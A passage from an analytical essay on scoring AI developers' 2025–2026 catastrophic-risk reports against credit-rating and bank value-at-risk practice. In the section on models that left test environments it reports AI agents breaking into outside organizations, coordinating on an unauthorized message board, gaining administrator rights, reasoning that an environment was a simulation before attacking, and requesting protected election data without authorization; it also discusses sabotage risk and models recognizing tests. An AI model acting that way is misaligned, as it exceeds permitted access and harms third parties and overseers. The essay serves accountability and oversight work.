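The upgrades would matter most to insurers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators set common rules, has approved new capital charges for CLOs that take effect on 31 December 2026. 9fin describes them as more lenient for investment-grade tranches and harsher for lower-rated ones. The actuaries who modelled the charges found low risk in senior tranches but a possible "cliff" in junior ones, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Working Group Receives Progress Report From The American Academy Of Actuaries* (2026). Their results depended on the recovery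 data, and Moody's lower recovery figures produced higher charges than S&P's (NAIC, 2026). Because the charges depend on the agencies' grades, an insurer would need less capital for a tranche that rose from A3 to A2 under a new Moody's stress, even though its loans and cushion had not changed.

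## AI developers' risk reports of 2025 and 2026, read as forecasts

When S&P set its AAA scenario, it could look up how many companies had failed in the Depression. AI developers warn of catastrophes that have no precedent, and they usually state the risk in words. To score such a statement, a reader needs to know the event, the date by which it would happen and the probability the developer assigns to it.

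### Anthropic's grades

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, now sets requirements for such reports.

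Anthropic graded four threats in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It called the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same grade to the risk that small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. It graded the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic has since renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and changed its grade.

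| Date | Where Anthropic stated it | Risk from misaligned models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 system card | Very low |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 system card | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 14 August 2026 | Risk Report | Low |
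| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 system card | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Low |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests. The June entry comes from the Mythos 5 card, in which Anthropic first wrote that the risk remained "low" and later changed this to "very low". The later wording fits the grades before and after it, so the first was probably a mistake.

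Anthropic assessed Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5, whose risk it had already graded "very low". In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, it said the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised the grade to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the "low" grade in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

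None of these grades comes with a probability or a deadline. "Low" could mean one chance in 100 or one in 10,000, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its estimate doubled in August or rose tenfold. Anthropic also says it considers both how much it adds to the risk from other developers and how large the risk would be if every developer behaved as it does. These can differ greatly, but the summary in the February report gives a single grade for each threat.

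### An event that nobody could observe

The event being forecast is also hard to identify. In the February report, sabotage means actions by a model that raise the risk of a future catastrophe. Anthropic's example of the size it had in mind was an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% without sabotage and 3% with it. A catastrophe could happen or not happen in either case, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the sabotage had mattered. Distinguishing the two rates would take nearly 800 independent histories, by the rough standard of two standard errors.

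Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the misalignment grade into eight claims, each with its own verbal grade. Anthropic treats risk as the probability that a harmful behaviour occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This structure is sensible for a numerical estimate, but Anthropic doesn't put numbers into it.

Anthropic gives four arguments that a hidden and severe form of misalignment, present across most of a model's behaviour, is "very unlikely". It says that its experience with earlier models and its testing of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that its experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and a reader starts from even odds. If the four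 arguments are independent, together they bring the probability down to about 0.2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the probability is about 10%, more than 40 times higher. Anthropic says that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and this could undermine several of the arguments at once.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concluded its claims implied a very low risk but chose "low" because it was uncertain. He points out that one of the claims, about deliberately engineered misalignment, was already graded "low", so the total could not have been any lower. He also finds some of the supporting arguments weak, especially the argument that safeguards would probably limit the damage from undetected misalignment.

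Anthropic's April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to naming evidence that could prove the company wrong, with a section on observations that could change its assessment. Such observations make a grade easier to revise, but the grade still can't be scored without a probability.

Outside reviewers have had limited access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used some unpublished material to examine the February report's section on automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August the grade was "low", and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this assessment as less confident than the earlier one because models had reached the ceiling of Anthropic's best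 task-based tests.

METR reviewed the August misalignment section on narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and did not try to assess the model's alignment or its compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

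### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main statements, made under its Preparedness Framework policy, concern what a model can do. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

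OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers can check that claim within weeks, so it is much easier to settle than Anthropic's grade. But the overview gives no probability that anyone will use Astra for a damaging attack or that Astra will carry one out unprompted, and no time period for either.

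OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra system card. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) logged an update to some of its alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix. Later readers can therefore see what the company believed at release, which isn't always possible with S&P's revised default tables.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company tests models against lower alert thresholds so that it has time to respond. As with OpenAI's levels, testers can determine whether a model has reached a critical capability level, but the framework gives no probability of harm or deadline for it.

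The most specific recent warning from a developer appeared in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he wrote in September that a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning gives a time frame and an amount of damage but no probability, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if the internet were still working normally in September 2027.

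Anthropic's legally required warnings to investors also lacked probabilities. When it filed for a stock market listing in October, it told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) describes another warning, that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Securities law encourages companies to mention every risk, and a long list without probabilities protects them whatever happens.

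### What the law asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to requiring forecasts. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, which they may express as a number, a matrix or a word such as "moderate". They must also estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than their current ones, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Someone could score that forecast within a few years. However, signatories send the full documents to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

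California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition is much clearer than the word "catastrophe", but Anthropic says its February report uses the term in its plain meaning and that separate compliance documents deal with statutory definitions.

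SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, which will publish anonymized totals starting in 2027. These incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and causing death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody during a test would probably not qualify. The totals will therefore cover the most serious events, which are rare, and leave out many of the minor ones that happen often enough to score.

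New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own procedures without comparing its past estimates with what happened. Neither the EU Code nor the laws in California and New York require developers to give a numerical probability of catastrophe or publish a record of how their earlier estimates turned out.

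### Models that left their test environments

Several developers learned in 2026 that models in testing or training had acted on other organizations' computers without permission. In the largest known case, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

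Anthropic began reviewing its own test records two days after OpenAI went public, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations, the first in April. A misconfigured test environment had left the models with internet access. By the time of Anthropic's stock market filing, the number of models involved had reached four. Ámbito's *Anthropic alertó sobre los peligros de la Inteligencia Artificial* reports that in the worst case a model gained administrator rights and accessed one person's private data. Anthropic says it found no sign that the models had coordinated, evaded oversight or pursued goals it had not set.

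Casar's office argues in its letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It also quotes the reasoning of Mythos 5, which correctly identified that the model's next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Safety researchers usually worry about the opposite error, in which a model behaves well because it recognizes a test.

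Mowshowitz puts the number of test runs with unintended internet access at 141,006. If that is right, the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed amount to about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that had run 10,000 such tests beforehand would have had about a four-in-five chance of seeing no break-in.

Meta and Google also reported incidents in which their models acted on outside systems. In late October, after Anthropic had raised its grade to "low", Ámbito reported that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, had requested access to protected election data from the state of Georgia without human authorization.

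| Developer | What it had stated beforehand | What happened | Was the statement wrong, vague or silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber capability levels | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | Silent on how often agents would leave a test |
| Anthropic | Misalignment risk "very low" | Models broke into outside organizations from April onwards | Too vague for the incidents to prove it wrong |
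| Anthropic | Known weapons risk "very low but not negligible", with filters in place | Filters were off on some platforms for 11 months | Silent about those platforms |
| Google and Meta | Safety frameworks based mainly on dangerous capabilities | Models acted on outside systems | Silent on how often this would happen |

Anthropic's "very low" grade wasn't refuted, because it rated the risk of contributing to a catastrophe and none occurred. But the grade was out of date when the company repeated it on 24 July. The first break-in had happened three months earlier, and Anthropic had begun its review on 23 July. It changed the grade three weeks after repeating it. The August report formally covered events only up to 15 July, so Anthropic deserves some credit for counting disclosures made after that date.

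Anthropic's definition of the threat also changed. In February, it included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz says that the August version excludes honest mistakes, and he objects that the harm in the Hugging Face case was mostly incidental. The four threats that Anthropic grades do not include cyberattacks, even though its incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests.

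### Eleven months without filters

The weapons row in the table is the clearest case of a flawed forecast. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that block help with biological weapons were off on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic issued its February grade during this period. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, the February report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk.

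Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, which came from about 50,000 contractors. The search flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. A score based on outcomes would therefore count the February grade as a success, although one of the safeguards behind it wasn't working everywhere. Anthropic concluded that other problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

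Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it assess the report's honesty. It judged the report mostly candid, but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that the report left out the most informative incident. Without this review, outsiders could not have known about the omission. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

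The same Russian article says that Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons, from models that significantly help attackers to models that can stand in for scarce human expertise. Unlike Moody's when it loosened its Aaa limit, Anthropic announced the change. The wording matters because in June the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet still placed the model below the threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model that seems harmless crosses it.

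### One testing firm behind two developers' incidents

Meta and Google both linked their incidents to tests run with the same outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic's tests also involved an outside partner. This is decent evidence that containment failures are correlated. If one firm sets up similar test environments for several developers, one mistake can expose models from all of them, and two incidents then count as closer to one independent trial than to two.

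The timing of the disclosures is weaker evidence. They came close together partly because OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic to look. The incidents were further apart, with Anthropic's first break-in in April and OpenAI's attack in July.

A shared testing firm, Irregular, also cannot explain what the models did once they had internet access. A faulty setup gives a model the opportunity to attack an outside system, but the model still has to take it. Models from different developers might take such opportunities for a common reason, such as similar training methods, but the link to Irregular doesn't show that. OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in a testing environment that no report so far has connected to Irregular.

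Because developers use outside tests as evidence for their safety claims, a flaw in the shared firm's tests could also make several companies' reports too optimistic at once. Three reassuring reports might then provide little more evidence than one.

### Numbers or words

One reason to give numerical estimates is that words communicate probabilities poorly. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. People inside an AI company probably disagree as much about what "low" means.

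SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to show that quantitative risk estimates are feasible. Its researchers model cyberattacks in steps, estimating the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. They then ask experts how much AI changes each quantity. Suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $40 million. People can check each part of the model separately, and security firms already count attempted attacks.

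The same arithmetic also supports the case against numbers. If the estimates of attempts, success rate and damage are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 27, so $40 million could be $1.5 million or more than $1 billion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar complaint about estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity, arguing that seemingly precise figures distract from the assumptions behind them and from the actual pathways to disaster. That is a good objection to a single headline number, but a weaker one to a model like SaferAI's, which sets out its pathways and assumptions.

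A developer also has reasons to report a low number. If a regulator banned models with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a company could adjust uncertain inputs until its estimate fell just below that limit, much as S&P's CPDO rating depended on a volatility figure from the bank selling the product. Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve this problem, because a company can choose "low" over "moderate" for the same reason and nobody can rerun the calculation.

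In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds, like OpenAI's Critical level, from risk thresholds, which state how likely and severe a harm must be to be unacceptable. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because current estimates of risk are unreliable. Risk thresholds could play a more direct role as the estimates improve. They also think that regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, since a company that profits from a model is badly placed to decide how much danger the public should accept.

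Their proposal seems right for decisions about releasing a model. But a developer that relies on capability thresholds never has to publish the risk estimate behind them, and outsiders cannot compare an unpublished forecast with what happens next.

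## A scorecard for AI risk reports: what the rating tables offer and how the extreme case could be judged

If regulators required AI developers to publish the risk estimates behind their capability thresholds, someone would need a format for comparing those estimates with what happened. Exhibit 1, the set of default and transition tables that every NRSRO must file, provides one for credit ratings, and its main fields have counterparts in AI.

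### Exhibit 1, field by field

| Field | Rating agency | AI developer | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is rated | A company or a security | All the models a developer runs, in-house or for customers | Only a handful of developers build the most capable models |
| Cohort date | 31 December | 1 January | Developers replace models within months |
| Grade | A letter from AAA to C | A probability for each event | Developers publish words such as "low" |
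| Event | Default | Each of a list of minor incidents, defined in advance | The developer is often the only witness |
| Horizon | One, three and ten years | Three months and one year | A ten-year forecast would cover systems that nobody has designed |
| Withdrawal | Debt paid off, or rating withdrawn | Model retired | A developer may retire a model because it misbehaved |

In one entry, a developer might estimate, as of 1 January, a 10% chance that one of its agents will gain unauthorized access to another organization's computers by 31 December. Other entries could cover a safety filter lapsing for more than a week, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a model switching off the software that monitors it. Each of these could happen without hurting anyone, and some happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored.

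S&P's 2024 cohort had about 6,800 companies, while five AI developers with 20 events each would make 100 forecasts a year. If every forecast is 10% and accurate, and the events are independent, between about four and 16 events will happen in 19 years out of 20. A year of data could therefore show that the true rate was 25% rather than 10%, but it couldn't distinguish 10% from 13%.

Models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic alone published system cards for four new releases between June and September 2026, so a table of individual models would lose much of its cohort before the year ended. It makes more sense to score the developer on all the models it runs, just as an agency rates a company whose bonds are issued and repaid over time. A January forecast would then have to allow for a model released in June, which is fair because the developer knows its own plans best.

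Some forecasts still have to concern a single model, such as how long it will run before its first serious incident. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows how to score such forecasts when the event may not have happened by a fixed cut-off. One of its examples is a system that forecasts river levels 168 hours ahead. If the river hasn't reached flood level by then, we know only that the flood will take longer than 168 hours, if it comes at all.

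Their solution is to score only the part of the forecast that falls inside the window. At every moment up to the cut-off, the scorer squares the difference between the stated probability that the event has already happened and the outcome (1 if it has, 0 if it hasn't), then adds up the results. This works for a full set of probabilities, and a similar score works for a statement such as "one chance in ten before day 60". It doesn't work for an expected time, which also depends on what happens after the window closes. Two developers might both give a 10% chance of an incident within 90 days, while one expects the rest of the risk to fall in the following month and the other expects it decades later. Their expected times differ enormously, but nothing that happens in the first 90 days can show which is more accurate. Developers should therefore forecast the chance of an event by a stated date.

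Taggart and colleagues leave aside cases that drop out at irregular times. Retired models are a hard example, since a model may be retired because of the very thing the forecast was about. Bank regulators treat missing data bluntly, counting any day without a usable figure as a failure. The AI equivalent would be to count a retired model as having had the incident unless its developer files a final account of its record. This would overstate the risk for developers with poor paperwork, but they could easily avoid that.

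Self-reporting is the worst of the problems. Lenders notice when a company misses a bond payment, but when a model breaks out of a test, the developer may be the only party able to see it. In 2026 some developers found incidents only after they went looking. Suppose two developers both have a true rate of 20% for some kind of incident, but one detects 90% of cases and the other 30%. Their published rates will be 18% and 6%, so the developer with the poorer monitoring will look three times as safe. To avoid rewarding developers for not looking for incidents, a scorecard needs reports from outside parties and random checks of the developers' logs.

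### Twenty events and two forecasts

Even a complete and honest table would not show how likely the events are to happen together, which is the question the mortgage ratings got wrong. Suppose developers A and B each list 20 precursor events and give every event a 10% chance of happening in the coming year. A assumes that the events are independent. B thinks that in one year in 20 a shared cause, such as a flaw in a monitoring tool that every team uses, raises the chance of every event to 60%. B puts the chance at about 7.4% in other years, which keeps the average at 10%.

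If the same events happen to both developers, their Brier scores on the individual events are identical, because scores added up event by event don't depend on the correlation each developer assumes. Their forecasts differ on the chance of ten or more events in the same year, which is about seven in a million under A's assumption and about 4.4% under B's. Almost all of B's 4.4% comes from the bad years, in which ten or more events happen 87% of the time.

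| Joint question: ten or more events in a year | A (independent) | B (shared cause) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.0007% | 4.4% |
| Chance of 19 years without it | 99.99% | 43% |
| Average Brier score after 19 quiet years | 0.0000 | 0.0019 |
| Average Brier score if it happens in year 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0475 |
| Total logarithmic penalty after 19 quiet years | 0.0001 | 0.85 |
| Total logarithmic penalty if it happens in year 20 | 11.8 | 4.0 |

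Nineteen quiet years are only about 2.3 times as likely on A's account as on B's (99.99% against 43%). A regulator who began with even odds would still give B's account a 30% chance. If ten or more events then happen in year 20, that outcome is about 6,100 times as likely on B's account as on A's, and the overall odds become about 2,600 to 1 in favour of B.

The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for joint questions about rare events. Over the 20 years, A's Brier score is only about 5% worse than B's, because the Brier penalty for one forecast cannot exceed 1, however overconfident the forecast was. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and it gives A about three times B's penalty.

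A regulator could learn more from quiet years by scoring forecasts of the exact number of events each year. Over 19 quiet years, A expects 38 events and B expects 28. If 38 happen, the odds favour A by about 15 to 1, and if 28 happen, they favour B by about 1.9 to 1. But most of this extra evidence is about the rate in ordinary years, which isn't A and B's main disagreement. A third developer might forecast 10% in ordinary years and 60% in one year in 20. It would expect the same 38 events as A, and 19 quiet years would count against it by only about 2.65 to 1.

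Recruiting more developers would help in estimating the ordinary rate but would not help much in estimating the risk from a shared cause. If one flaw can affect all of them in the same year, ten developers still provide only one trial of that risk a year.

Ranking the developers against each other every year would do harm because, as Paleka and colleagues warn, a forecaster who bets every answer on a single scenario can top such a table more often than a calibrated one. A developer that privately agreed with B's 10% forecast could report 7.4% for every event. It could then expect a better Brier score than B in 19 years out of 20, and a worse one only in the year when the forecast mattered.

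### What a score can and can't show about extremes

Even with unlimited data, scoring extremes has mathematical limits. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that under any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score yet disagree completely about the far tail.

Suppose the damage from incidents follows a distribution *G* with a thin tail, so that enormous losses are practically impossible. Another distribution, *F*, has a heavy tail. A forecaster reports a blend that gives *F* a small weight λ and *G* the remaining 1 − λ. However small λ is, the blend has a heavy tail, because far enough out nearly all of the remaining probability comes from *F*. Yet its expected score is worse than the best possible score by at most

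λ/(1 − λ) × [S(*G*, *F*) − S(*F*, *F*)]

where S(*G*, *F*) is the expected score of someone who forecasts *G* when *F* is true. If the bracket equals 1 and λ is 0.001, the forecaster loses about 0.001 at most. By shrinking λ, the forecaster can make the loss as small as they like and still report a heavy tail.

Similar algebra applies to the more dangerous mistake of reporting the thin-tailed *G* when the blend is the truth. The expected loss is then at most λ times the same bracket, so a forecaster who leaves out a small chance of a very different world loses almost nothing on average.

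Brehmer and Strokorb show that the result applies to a family of tail measures. One is the coefficient of tail dependence, which describes how readily two quantities become extreme together. Agencies that rated mortgage pools needed to know something very similar.

The 20-event scorecard can still work despite this result, because the result concerns how probability fades beyond every level, whereas "ten or more of these 20 events" names one level and has a yes-or-no answer that a proper rule can score. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people who study tails often want something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which is easier to score. A scorecard should therefore ask for the chance of at least five, ten and 15 events, not for a description of the tail. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples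 even when a suitable score exists. A good score at ten events also doesn't justify extrapolating to a catastrophe that lies well beyond all 20.

Waiting for a disaster and asking who saw it coming is a poor way to judge forecasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a signal that a skilled forecaster could see and noise that nobody could. One forecaster reported the signal. Another always forecast zero, the long-run average. The third, called the extremist in the paper, always added 2.5 to the signal. This table gives each forecaster's average squared error.

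| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the signal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Adds 2.5 to the signal | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best if only extreme outcomes count. Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal with real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best of four economic models over the whole period lost its lead when they scored only the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if nobody checks a forecast until a catastrophe happens, forecasters can exaggerate without penalty and get great credit if the catastrophe comes. This is a reason to discount lists of successful warnings, whether from Egan-Jones or from someone who has predicted an AI disaster every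 year.

Statisticians have designed proper scores that give extra weight to the extreme region without rewarding the extremist. But if none of 100 outcomes passes the threshold for that region, such a score can depend only on how much probability each forecast placed beyond it, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better even if it is wrong. The 19 quiet years favour A for the same reason.

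Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to score every case. It is also sound to group cases by forecast, for example by taking everything that developers called a 10% risk and checking what share of it happened. Looking only at the disasters and checking who had warned of them is not sound.

### How bank supervisors test value-at-risk

Banks already work under a scorecard of this type. A bank uses a model to estimate its value-at-risk, the trading loss it should exceed on only one day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the internationally agreed banking rules, requires the bank to compare this estimate with its daily results over 250 trading days. Each day with a larger loss counts as a breach, so an accurate model should produce two or three a year. The number of breaches puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone and sets a multiplier used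 to calculate the capital it must hold.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities used to set the zones. The last column below is for a faulty model whose limit covers 97% of days instead of 99%.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if it covers only 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
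| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The Basel Committee rejected a simple pass mark because no single cutoff reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. Failing every model with five or more breaches in 250 days would fail 10.8% of accurate models and still pass 43.9% of models that cover only 98% of days. The amber zone is for results that could come from either a good model or a bad one, and supervisors should ask the bank for more information before they act. AI developers would provide far less data than a bank does in 250 days, so an AI scorecard would need a wide amber zone too.

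These odds assume that the days are independent, and in the financial crisis they weren't. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that large banks' figures were highly conservative before the crisis, then had too many breaches during it, bunched together. In a later version of the study, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) report that the figures were overly conservative again afterwards. The zones can't give early warning of this pattern, because a bank with no breaches is green. A model with no breaches for nine years and 25 in a crisis in the tenth would have breaches on exactly 1% of days overall, but it would be green for the first nine years.

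The zones also don't reflect the size of a breach. A bank that exceeds its limit four times is green whether it does so by $1 million or $1 billion each time. The bank has to document and explain every breach, so a supervisor would learn how large they were, but the multiplier would not change. An AI scorecard that counted break-ins would have the same problem if it treated a model that read one public file and a model that copied a hospital's records as one incident each.

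Regulators tried to fix the problem of size by changing the measure. Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR* reports a plan to replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the threshold. The mathematician Paul Embrechts objected, in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, that nobody could properly test the new measure against results. His objection had merit because no scoring rule works for expected shortfall alone, but Brehmer and Strokorb explain that one does work if the bank reports expected shortfall and value-at-risk together. Under the current rules, capital depends on expected shortfall, while the daily test still counts breaches of value-at-risk.

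The rules' method of counting breaches would suit AI well. Banks count once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had if nobody had traded after the previous day's close, and the larger count applies. A developer could likewise report both the incidents that happened and those that would have happened if staff hadn't stepped in. Counting the second kind would keep a model from looking safe only because staff happened to prevent an incident.

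### Remedies for the untested extreme

The routine score gives so little information about the extreme case that regulators would need to supplement it. They have at least six ways to do this.

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scored joint questions | Low: a few more forecasts a year | Decades of quiet years prove little |
| Extreme scenarios set by an outsider | Moderate: staff time and a competent regulator | Covers only what the outsider imagines, with no probability attached |
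| Published correlation assumptions | Low: the developer has to make them anyway | Nobody can confirm them from quiet years |
| Model audits | High: access to internal systems and expert staff | Can expose a baseless forecast but can't supply the right number |
| Reciprocal scoring | Moderate: two separate panels of forecasters | The panels may share the same mistaken beliefs |
| Liability after the event | Low until the event, then very high | Comes after the harm, which may exceed what the developer can pay |

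Joint questions take so little effort that there's no good reason to leave them out. They mainly put the disagreement on record. Before 2007, a reader could not easily have seen that two analysts with the same view of each mortgage disagreed 200-fold about the senior tranche. With joint questions, A and B would have to publish 0.0007% and 4.4%, and anyone could then ask A to justify its figure.

Scenarios set by an outsider avoid probabilities altogether. For certain portfolios of credit derivatives, Basel Committee (2020) requires the bank to assume that three, and then four, of the companies whose failure would cost it most default at once and that lenders recover nothing. The bank can't argue that this is too unlikely to consider. S&P's AAA scenario is also extreme, but S&P chose it and then eased it after a calm decade. For AI, a regulator might ask a developer what would stop its agents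 if every outside test environment had an open internet connection on the same day and the monitoring software was down. The regulator would learn a good deal from the answer about the developer's defences, but nothing about routes to disaster that the regulator had not thought of.

To publish correlation assumptions, developers would first have to make some. The Basel Committee says that banks that assume the leftover movements in their models are uncorrelated must be ready to demonstrate it. If they set the model's coefficients by judgement, they must explain the choice and show that it doesn't understate the risk. Developers could publish the chance that any two named events happen in the same year, which is 1% for A and about 2.3% for B. But in B's ordinary years, two given events coincide only about 0.5% of the time, half as often as A forecasts, so B's claim that the events are linked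 would look worse each year until the shared cause appeared, even if it were true.

An audit can be done before any event occurs. Banks, for example, also check the risk model itself, trading desk by trading desk. The bank compares 250 days of profits and losses from its risk model with those from its main pricing systems. If the rank correlation between the two falls below 0.70, or their distributions differ by too much, the desk may not use its own model to set capital. The comparison tests whether the model includes the factors that affect the bank's results, and a desk can fail it without ever having had a breach.

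An auditor of an AI risk report could do the equivalent by listing every platform the report relies on and checking that the safeguards were running on each. Such a check might have caught Anthropic's missing filters within weeks. But a developer with a defensible procedure would probably pass even if it were wrong about how AI systems will behave in unprecedented conditions, as the rating agencies might have passed despite being wrong about house prices.

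Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that nobody will ever settle. Two panels of forecasters estimate, say, the chance that AI causes a million deaths by 2050. Each panel also predicts the other's answer and is rewarded for accuracy. Since the panels can't confer, their best strategy is usually to reason carefully about the question and assume the other panel will too. The method rewards effort, and an outside panel has no AI model to sell, but the method also rewards consensus. Two panels of mortgage analysts in 2006 would probably have scored well by predicting that the other expected house prices to keep rising.

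Liability may be the strongest incentive to prevent moderate harms, but it is probably weaker for extreme ones. S&P and Moody's together agreed to pay about $2.2 billion in their federal and state settlements, eight years or more after the worst ratings. That was about half of 1% of what investors in mortgage CDOs stood to lose. A developer that expected to pay so small a share of the losses it caused would have little reason to spend much more on safety, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no company left to sue.

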